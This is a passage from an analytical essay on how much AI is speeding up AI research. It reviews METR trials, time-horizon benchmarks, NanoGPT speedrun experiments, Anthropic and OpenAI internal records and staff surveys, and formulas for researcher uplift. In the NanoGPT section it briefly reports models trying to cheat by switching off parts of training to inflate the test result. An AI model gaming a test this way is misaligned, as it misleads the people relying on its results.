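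TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate how much the missing tasks could matter. The overall speedup in METR's data was 6%. It was 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The largest estimated speedup for any one developer was 25%. When TFD assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the most favourable ones in the data, the overall speedup rose to 20%. TFD describes this as a rough exercise, and it extrapolates only from tasks that developers were willing to submit. If developers withheld many tasks like the twenty-hour one, the true speedup could be far higher.

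Running several agents at once also made working time hard to measure. A developer who supervised three agents on three tasks for two hours might record two hours for each task, and the trial would then count six hours of work instead of two. Errors like this most affect the heaviest users of AI, who most resemble researchers at an AI company. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them.

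METR concluded from conversations with participants that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers its data only very weak evidence of how much more. Even the more favorable of the two estimates, taken at face value, would contribute little to the alternating loop. In Kwa's model, a coding uplift of 1.22 gives a researcher uplift of 1.10 and makes AI progress about 6% faster.

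AI also changes which tasks people choose to do. METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. If a researcher uses AI to make an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken twenty hours by hand, the uplift on that new task is twentyfold. But if the researcher would never have made the chart without AI, then AI didn't save them nineteen hours, and the chart's value may be small. A trial based on an existing to-do list mostly measures uplift on old tasks and can miss useful new work, while a measure of total output can overstate the value of new work.

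### Giving everyone the same task

Researchers can stop developers from holding back tasks by assigning the task. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) describes an early experiment in which Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a web server in JavaScript. GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a person types, raised their productivity by 55.8%. The weakness of this design is that the result depends on the chosen task. An AI model can learn from many published examples of a simple web server, but a developer working on a mature project may be solving a problem unique to that project.

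METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) applies the method to a task closer to AI research. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further). METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, so nobody worked without AI. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

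This result is especially relevant to the alternating loop because it measures how much a new tool adds for people who already have its predecessor. Anthropic released the two models about four months apart. If coding took up half of researchers' time and Fable 5 sped up all of that coding by a factor of 1.8, Kwa's formulas would imply about 18% faster AI progress than with Opus 4.6.

That is probably too generous. Speeding up a script suits AI unusually well, because the goal is fixed and timing the script immediately shows whether a change helped. The easiest improvements also tend to come first, so reaching the same result 1.8 times as fast doesn't mean ending the day with a result 1.8 times as good. METR's pilot also compared two AI models with each other, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

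### From faster coding to finished software

Timing individual developers doesn't show what happens to their code afterwards. Some companies have run trials in which they gave AI tools to some staff and counted finished work. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* describes three such trials by Cui and colleagues, with 4,867 developers in total. The developers completed 26% more tasks with AI, and the less experienced ones gained more. In related work, access to Copilot raised the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) per week by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and by 7.5–8.7% at Accenture.

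In those studies, Copilot mainly suggested code, while current agents can write and run whole programs. Chen and Stratton (*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, 2026) studied both kinds of tool using records of 300 million work events at 718 companies. They compared companies that adopted the tools at different times. This method is weaker than random assignment because it assumes that, without the tools, early adopters would have followed the same path as later ones. But the study covers ordinary work on a larger scale than any trial has.

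Both kinds of tool made coding more productive, but the companies' software output didn't rise as much. After companies adopted agents, code reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that review had become a bottleneck. The literature review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites similar data that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual developers still became more productive, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than their productivity.

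Anthropic has encountered the same bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict, but AI researchers may be able to avoid some of it. A bank has to maintain its software for years, while a researcher may run a script once, read the result and delete the code. Someone or something still has to check the script, because a bug can lead to a false conclusion, but the code doesn't need to be easy for a colleague to extend.

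### How long a task AI can complete alone

Researchers can also test what AI completes without a programmer. For this, METR introduced the *time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with 50% probability. When an agent succeeds at a task that takes a person two hours, it typically finishes several times faster than the person would.

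METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages how long their successful attempts take. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate. In simplified form, the curve is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

Here $P$ is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $k$ sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. With $k = 1$, an agent with an eight-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

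According to Anthropic, time horizons once doubled about every seven months and more recently about every four, a rate that amounts to eightfold growth in a year. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks. Early results from another benchmark, MirrorCode, had already shown AI completing some coding tasks that would take a person weeks.

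*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update based on a new set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the additions as much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgement than at coding.

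#### What a time horizon leaves out

The people METR times are new to each task, like a newly hired freelancer. Someone who already knows the code might do in two hours what takes them eight, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day. Success also varies between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

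METR's older tasks are also self-contained, and a computer can score the answers. SWE-bench, a widely used test, gives a model a real bug report and counts the repair as successful if it passes the project's tests. Models' scores rose from low single digits to nearly the maximum in two years. But code can pass every test and still be badly organised or hard for colleagues to use. In follow-up research, METR scored the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks, and AI performance dropped substantially.

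Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single measurement. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Including failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

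Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI models, two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as thirty-minute tasks, but beyond that range difficulty rose steadily with length. The tenfold increase from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier for AI than the tenfold increase from thirty minutes to five hours. This complicates estimates such as Tadepalli's, which assumes that each doubling of the horizon automates the same share of the remaining human work.

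AI also performs much better on benchmarks than in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures from OpenAI and Google on tasks that AI does inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every four months, a gap of that size means the workplace lags the benchmarks by about 20 months. Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the lag may be getting longer. Some of the gap may reflect how staff choose to use AI, since a company can't observe success on long tasks that its researchers never delegate.

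### Improving training code

The training-code test that Anthropic gives to each new model is a small version of the experimental part of AI research. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

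These multiples don't apply to the training of a leading model. Anthropic notes that they depend heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started with the same code. The comparison with people is less complete because it measures how long a person takes to reach a fourfold speedup, but not how much speedup a person could achieve in a month.

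AI has made much smaller gains on code that experts have already optimized. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible, and its participants have spent years removing waste. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) describes two weeks in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked on a version of the problem where the goal is to minimize training steps. Both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, with Opus reaching 2,930.

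That is an improvement of 2%. The agents did about 10,000 runs, using roughly 14,000 hours of computing time on Nvidia H200 chips, equivalent to 42 chips running nonstop for two weeks. This is feasible for a small model, but testing thousands of ideas on a full-sized one would be impossible.

METR (2026) cautions that reports of AI contributions to such problems favour successes, and that the contributions are hard to compare with the human effort involved. It proposed measuring an *expenditure horizon*, the level of spending beyond which an AI agent costs more than people would for the same progress. The Decoder reports that on NanoGPT, individual models had expenditure horizons in the low thousands of dollars, while the total human effort was worth an estimated $250,000. A reviewer admired one low-level optimization by GPT-5.5 but considered most of the other changes parameter tweaking.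 The models also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end, which improved the test result but would have been useless in practice.

METR concluded that AI working alone had barely contributed to progress on NanoGPT. That conclusion was soon out of date, because the study only covered models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, the model performed strongly on a limited-budget version of the NanoGPT competition. Partly for that reason, METR considered it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR still thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research and development.

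A leading company's training code is probably more like the NanoGPT code than the code in Anthropic's test, because expert engineers have worked on it for years. So the 52-fold speedup is a poor guide to how much AI could improve that code. But companies constantly write code for new experiments, and no expert has worked on much of it. AI can save a lot of time and compute on that newer code.

### An open-ended research problem

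An AI optimizing code doesn't choose what to investigate. Other tests are closer to complete research projects. In CORE-Bench, for example, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they could complete nearly all of the tasks. Reproducing a paper requires careful work, but it doesn't require coming up with the research idea.

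In April 2026, Anthropic let a group of Claude agents work on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, and shared their findings with each other.

Anthropic scored the results between a floor and a ceiling. The floor was how well the weak supervisor performed by itself, and the ceiling was how well the strong model performed after training on correct answers. The score was the share of the gap that a method closed:

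$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97%. For example, if the floor were 60% correct and the ceiling 80%, the researchers' method would get 64.6% and the agents' method 79.4%.

The agents worked 800 hours in total, while two people working full-time for a week would work about 80. But a company can run many agents in parallel, and the project used about $18,000 of compute, or around $22 per agent-hour. For a well-defined problem, that is cheap compared with a researcher's salary.

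The result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. One plausible reason is that the agents could try many ideas and keep whatever raised the score, including some that worked only in that set-up. Human researchers overfit in the same way, but they usually try fewer ideas. A method is useful in the alternating loop only if it improves the next real model, so the score on the small problem overstates the discovery's value.

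People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. This matters because a good score lets an agent work on an open question by trial and error, and many questions in AI research have no such score. The experiment shows that once one exists, agents can do most of the work and can do it very well.

### Tests of research taste

Deciding what to investigate is harder to test, because researchers rarely find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Anthropic studied real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude Code on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It gave several Claude models the work up to each moment and asked them to suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session ended,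 judged whether the model or the researcher chose better.

Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With only 129 moments, either figure could be off by about eight percentage points by chance, but the improvement is probably real.

The choice of moments gave the models a big advantage, since Anthropic already knew that the researcher had made a poor decision in every one of them. When Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If research were a mixture of these two kinds of moment, Mythos Preview would beat the researcher more than half the time only if detours made up over two-thirds of the moments. A more practical use would be to let the researcher lead and have the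 AI suggest alternatives when the work seems to be going wrong, although researchers on a detour often don't know it yet.

The low score on strong human moves also shows that the Claude judge didn't simply prefer Claude's suggestions. But AI judges can fail in other ways. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge built to decide whether a client would accept a piece of work. Researchers adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on four earlier models, whose work people had accepted 3.3% of the time. When they applied it to two newer models, it accepted far too much. A judge that was accurate for one generation can therefore exaggerate the progress of the next, perhaps because newer models produce work that looks better without being acceptable.

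METR has used people to assess more open-ended work. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, which is part of METR's own job. Its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a test of reasoning on questions whose answers can't easily be checked. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used another task, called Sunlight, in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report.

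Results are similar for ordinary office research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Training methods help explain why judgement lags behind coding. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to good ones. This method works best when a computer can check the answer immediately. A research direction may take months to produce results, and people may disagree about whether it succeeded.

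Anthropic thinks AI could eventually acquire research taste, as it learned to explain why a joke is funny. The rise from 51% to 64% gives this view some support. But those decisions concerned the next step in a session, where the outcome was soon known, and METR's staff found nothing useful when they asked AI to decide for itself what was worth testing.

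## Records and staff surveys from inside AI companies

AI companies can record how much code their researchers add, how many AI agents they run and which tasks they hand over to AI. These records cover real AI research, which most trials don't, but they have no comparison group, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a second team building the same model without AI. The companies therefore have to compare current work with past work, or ask staff to imagine working without the tools.

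### Code at Anthropic

Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of the code that engineers merged into the company's codebase. By May 2026 it was writing more than 80%, according to Anthropic. In a securities filing that October, the company put the September share at over 90%, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

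Claude's share may have grown less over the summer than these figures suggest. The May figure covers only lines merged to production, and Anthropic's leaders had already estimated 90% or more for a broader total that included scripts and experimental code. The May figure is also probably too low, because Anthropic's tracking software misses some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining lines came from other programs that generate code.

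AI can write a high share of a company's code with a large gain in productivity or with none. If AI writes 90% of the code, total output is ten times higher if people type as much as before, but unchanged if they type a tenth as much. In October 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of code with very little value.

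Anthropic has also published the total amount of code merged per engineer per day. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, started to rise when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as agents began to work alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, it was eight times the 2024 level. In the third quarter, according to the securities filing, engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

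If Anthropic counted both figures the same way, code per engineer grew more than fivefold in a single quarter, after taking about two years to grow eightfold. That is possible, since the company's models improved a lot in those months. But the first figure is for merged code, while the second is for code "contributed", which could also include scripts and experiments.

A few heavy users could also explain part of the jump. Anthropic attributed the eightfold increase to "the typical engineer" in one passage and to engineers "on average" in another, which can be very different. Suppose nine engineers each write 8 times as much code as in 2024, while a tenth engineer runs enough agents to write 378 times as much. The typical engineer's increase is still eightfold, but the average is 45-fold. Without a published definition that covers both quarters, it is hard to tell from the figures how fast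 the rise happened, though they are good evidence that it was large.

Together, the volume and share figures show that people can have typed little of this code. In the second quarter, volume per engineer was eight times the old level, and up to 20% of it came from something other than Claude. That remainder is as much as 1.6 times what an engineer used to write in total. If the later figures are comparable, a 10% remainder of 45 times the old volume would be 4.5 times the old total. Engineers who now mostly direct agents are surely not typing 4.5 times as much as before. Either other software generated most of the remainder, or Claude's true share is well above 90%. Claude's share would have to be about 98% for the remainder to equal a 2024 engineer's whole output.

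Anthropic has some evidence that Claude's code works. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended problems, up from 26% six months earlier. Another Claude model counts a session as a success if Claude clearly finished the job and the user didn't have to correct it. The success rate can also change when staff bring different problems. Anthropic relies on staff opinion to judge whether colleagues can easily build on the code. Many employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though not everyone agreed.

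### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic's automation index, published in September 2026, covers the rest of AI research as well as coding, using the six-level scale from AL0 to AL5. Claude counts as leading a task at AL4, where people only supervise. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a case that seems to fit that level. Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline at Anthropic, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

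To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. According to IT之家, the company sorted them into 542 categories, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude evaluator then assigned a level. Anthropic weighted the tasks by human working time, so a ten-hour task counted for more than a ten-minute one.

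In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may exaggerate the change, because the measure has a cut-off. Suppose Claude did 45% of every task in February and 55% in August. The share of tasks in which it did more than half the work would jump from zero to 100%, although its contribution had grown by less than a quarter. Anthropic's levels depend on more than a percentage, but many similar tasks could still have reached AL4 at about the same time. The index could later stall for the same reason, if the remaining tasks are far from the cut-off.

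It's also hard to infer a speedup from the index. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, researchers would be about 1.35 times as productive, by Amdahl's law. The real gain could be larger because Claude also collaborated on most of the remaining work, or smaller because supervising an agent takes time.

Using Claude as the rater is an obvious weakness. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge became too generous when it scored newer models, which shows that such a rater can go wrong without anyone intending it. The records may be a bigger problem. If a researcher spent a morning working out what to ask for and then typed two sentences, the log would contain only those sentences and the hours of work Claude did afterwards. The July sample probably also includes jobs that staff took on only because Claude had made them easy, and Claude is especially likely to lead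 those.

People could check a random sample of the ratings, ideally by asking the staff who did the work. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor measures like this one.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by that month. The company defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

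The definition doesn't set a success rate or limit how often a person can correct the agent. An agent could qualify by finishing one such task in ten, or by finishing nine in ten with hourly corrections. OpenAI's data suggest that human direction was substantial. Over the six months before the report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

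By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, the report's most quoted figure. Until June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human day, including helper agents that other agents start. Four agents running for about six hours each would produce the same figure whether or not they solved the problem.

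Runtime can fall even as agents become more useful, for example when a new model finishes in one hour what used to take three. OpenAI's rising total therefore reflects some mixture of more tasks, longer tasks and more agents working in parallel.

The dollar value of AI use is a slightly better guide because the chips that run agents could instead train models or serve customers. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. By October, the median had reached $2,400, according to The Rundown AI, and the heaviest users were using as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). At 250 working days a year, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000.

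OpenAI's own costs are lower than its list prices, and some of the increase may come from more expensive models. Still, OpenAI evidently thinks agents are worth using a lot of chips on. Because of the gap between the median and the top tenth, a company-wide average is a poor guide to how a typical researcher works. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

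In the September report, OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share. Experiments per researcher were also at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although researchers had much more compute to run them with.

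### How often OpenAI's agents finish a task

In November OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). By then, agents were averaging 5.7 workdays of runtime per researcher per day. The more informative figures are for what they finished without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

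Coding agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Monitoring may be easier because the agent mostly has to notice that something has gone wrong, while serving code has to be fast and reliable inside a large existing system.

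These differences make the overall trend harder to interpret, because researchers changed what they delegated. If agents did only those two kinds of work and did not get better at either, an increase in monitoring from 10% to 40% of tasks would still raise the overall success rate from about 30% to 47%. OpenAI acknowledges that its task mix changed, and it had already reported in September that agents were doing more monitoring.

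The mix of tasks could also hide progress, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder problems, which would lower the success rate. The same models improved quickly on tests with fixed tasks, so at least part of the rise from 23% to 46% is probably real, but OpenAI's figures can't show how much.

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify sessions by whether they succeeded, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. If 40 sessions out of 100 succeed, 30 fail and 30 are unclear, this method gives a success rate of 57%, while the true rate could be from 40% to 70%. Unclear outcomes are probably most common in open-ended research, where a plausible result may take weeks to confirm.

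Even so, these rates are useful because they come from jobs researchers wanted done. They are also consistent with the gap Naam found between benchmarks and real work at OpenAI and Google.

A 46% success rate can still save a lot of time if failures are quick to spot. Suppose a researcher delegates ten three-hour tasks, spends 20 minutes on each writing instructions and checking the result, and redoes the failed tasks by hand. With five successes, the ten tasks take a little over 18 hours instead of 30. The researcher saves no time if the instructions and checking take an hour and a half per task.

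OpenAI also interviewed staff, who criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. That contributes more directly to the alternating loop than faster coding does, though a few interviews can't show how large the contribution was. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better than AI at coming up with ideas.

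### What staff say about their own productivity

Companies can use surveys to ask staff directly about the comparison that company records lack. In an earlier survey by Anthropic, employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive with it. They said they spent only slightly less time on each kind of task but produced considerably more. Most thought they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

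The answers were much higher by March 2026, when Anthropic used Slack to poll 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic found the result plausible but expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

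Redwood Research was more sceptical in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It thinks a real fourfold gain would be a reason to expect powerful AI radically sooner. It also thinks better measurement inside companies is hard but doable.

METR ran a more detailed survey between February and April 2026. Its 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of value created were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the question.

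New tasks of little value, like the interactive chart in METR's earlier example, could explain the difference. Suppose a researcher works as before for 36 hours of a 40-hour week and spends the other four using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 156 hours, so the researcher counts as 3.9 times as fast, even if the website adds almost nothing to the project.

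METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys count such tasks at the full time they would have taken by hand. The wording of the March poll should have reduced this problem by excluding projects people wouldn't otherwise have done, but respondents may have ignored the restriction or interpreted it loosely. Someone who would have done the project anyway can still add charts, tests and side experiments that they would have skipped before.

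OpenAI instead asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up in exchange for three months of access to its best agents, and the median answer was 40%. If that is the most they would give up, a team of six with agents is worth about as much to them as a team of ten without, which implies a gain of about 1.7-fold. A fourfold gain would justify giving up three-quarters of the team. People may be reluctant to give up colleagues even hypothetically, so 1.7 could be too low.

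| Survey | Respondents | What they estimated | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 130 research staff | Output with AI compared with none | About 4× |
| METR, February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Speed | 3× |
| METR, February–April 2026 | The same people | Value of their work | 1.4× to 2× |
| OpenAI, published November 2026 | 101 people | Share of their team they would trade for agents | 40%, equivalent to about 1.7× |

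The respondents worked in different places and used different models, so differences in the questions don't fully explain the gaps between rows. But the two surveys on what AI was worth had results of 2 or less, even though OpenAI's staff had much newer tools than METR's respondents. That makes Anthropic's fourfold figure look more like a measure of speed or volume than of value.

#### Why these answers may be wrong

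The basic difficulty is that someone who has used AI every day for a year has to guess how long the same work would take without it, and may remember their old pace as slower than it was. METR's early-2025 trial remains the only study that has compared such guesses with measured times for the same people. Participants overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points, though their tools were much older than today's.

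METR's respondents also gave somewhat inconsistent answers. One question asked how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked what fraction of that value they would have produced without AI. Someone who answers "two months" to the first should answer "half" to the second, but the typical answers didn't match. Their answers about different years show an upward trend, which is easier to believe than any of the individual figures. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 in March 2025, reported 2 for March 2026 and forecast 2.5 for March 2027.

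METR checked the answers of the seven people who gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more, and doubted most of them. It could look at public work from two of these people and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others. It thought a fifth really did have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though probably with a smaller gain in value. It had too little information about the other two.

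METR's employees gave lower estimates than any other group. They knew about the earlier trial, so they may have corrected for people's tendency to exaggerate. Alternatively, they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less in their jobs. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

Survey results also depend on who responds. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views on AI were probably more likely to answer. In a Slack poll at an AI company, enthusiasts may respond first, and colleagues can often see their answers. Employees also have a personal stake in the results, since they build the product and may own shares in the company.

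METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, because they have to decide whether AI is worth its cost and can compare employees. It also suggests a more demanding version of the question about giving up AI, in which METR would actually take the tools away from some respondents, giving people a reason to think harder about their answers. In the original version, the median respondent said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, but some named more than their whole salary.

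### More activity than progress

Code volume has also risen sharply outside AI companies. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, or roughly 14 billion a year. The amount of useful software is unlikely to have grown fourteenfold, since AI code can be wordier than human code and agents may save their work more often than people do. The same factors probably explain part of the eightfold increase at Anthropic, which says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

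OpenAI's data on tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, show a similar pattern. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. For legal staff, the increase was thirteenfold, which does not mean that they did thirteen times as much legal work.

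Much of the new activity is work that people would otherwise have left undone. In Anthropic's earlier survey, such work made up 27% of what Claude assisted with, including useful extras such as interactive dashboards. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that they would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but the company hadn't previously thought them worth four years of an engineer's time.

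A commenter on Redwood Research's blog thought measures such as the share of work done by AI were relatively useless because AI changes which work a company does. If staff start a thousand minor jobs and let agents lead all of them, Claude's share of the work rises even if the important research goes no faster.

Activity measures can also miss real gains. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them to improve other systems instead. Posts in one of the main channels for technical help also declined. An agent that answers a technical question may write only a few lines of text, but the researcher gets help without waiting or interrupting a colleague, and the volume of code doesn't reflect the time saved.

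Companies also choose which figures to publish, and they have a financial interest in how people read them. OpenAI repeated the 3.1 agent workdays in a business essay, near a passage on how subscriptions and usage-based pricing let customers spend more as they find more value. When Anthropic reported its 90% share and 45-fold increase, it was preparing for what could be the largest initial public offering ever, as Chan and Huamani of the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

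AI companies sometimes have an incentive to give low estimates of AI's abilities. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automating research because it couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR (2026) reviewed the report and said this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions.

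Anthropic showed METR its internal data for 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026, and METR reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other companies develop AI faster.

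## Estimating how much faster AI progress has become

Before METR's visit, outsiders had to estimate the progress speedup at Anthropic from the few figures the company had published. In July 2026, Kwa started from the eightfold rise in merged code. With half of research time spent on coding, the simplest formula gives a researcher uplift of about 2.8. Kwa then tested how much this estimate would change if the formula or the code count were wrong. The modelling is Kwa's own, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it.

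### Why eight times the code gives a stable answer

The simple formula sets the elasticity of substitution between code and other work to 1. Kwa replaces it with a more general formula in which this elasticity, $\sigma$, can take any value. A higher $\sigma$ means that extra code can more easily make up for a shortage of other work.

Suppose that AI makes each hour of coding $g$ times as productive, gives no help with anything else, and leaves researchers free to divide their time as well as possible. Then the researcher uplift $U$ and the growth in code output $M$ are

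$$U = \left[\beta\, g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}, \qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

where $\beta$ is the share of time that went to coding before AI. Since $M$ is 8, each choice of $\sigma$ leads to one value of $g$ and one of $U$.

Changing $\sigma$ has two effects on the estimate. If code can easily replace other work, people move their time into coding, so it takes a smaller speedup per hour to explain eight times the code. That lowers the estimate. But each gain in coding is then worth more to the research as a whole, which raises it. Near $\sigma = 1$, and writing $m$ for $\ln M$, the net effect is

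$$\Delta \ln U \approx (\sigma - 1)\,\beta\,(1-\beta)\; m\left(\frac{m}{2} - 1\right)$$

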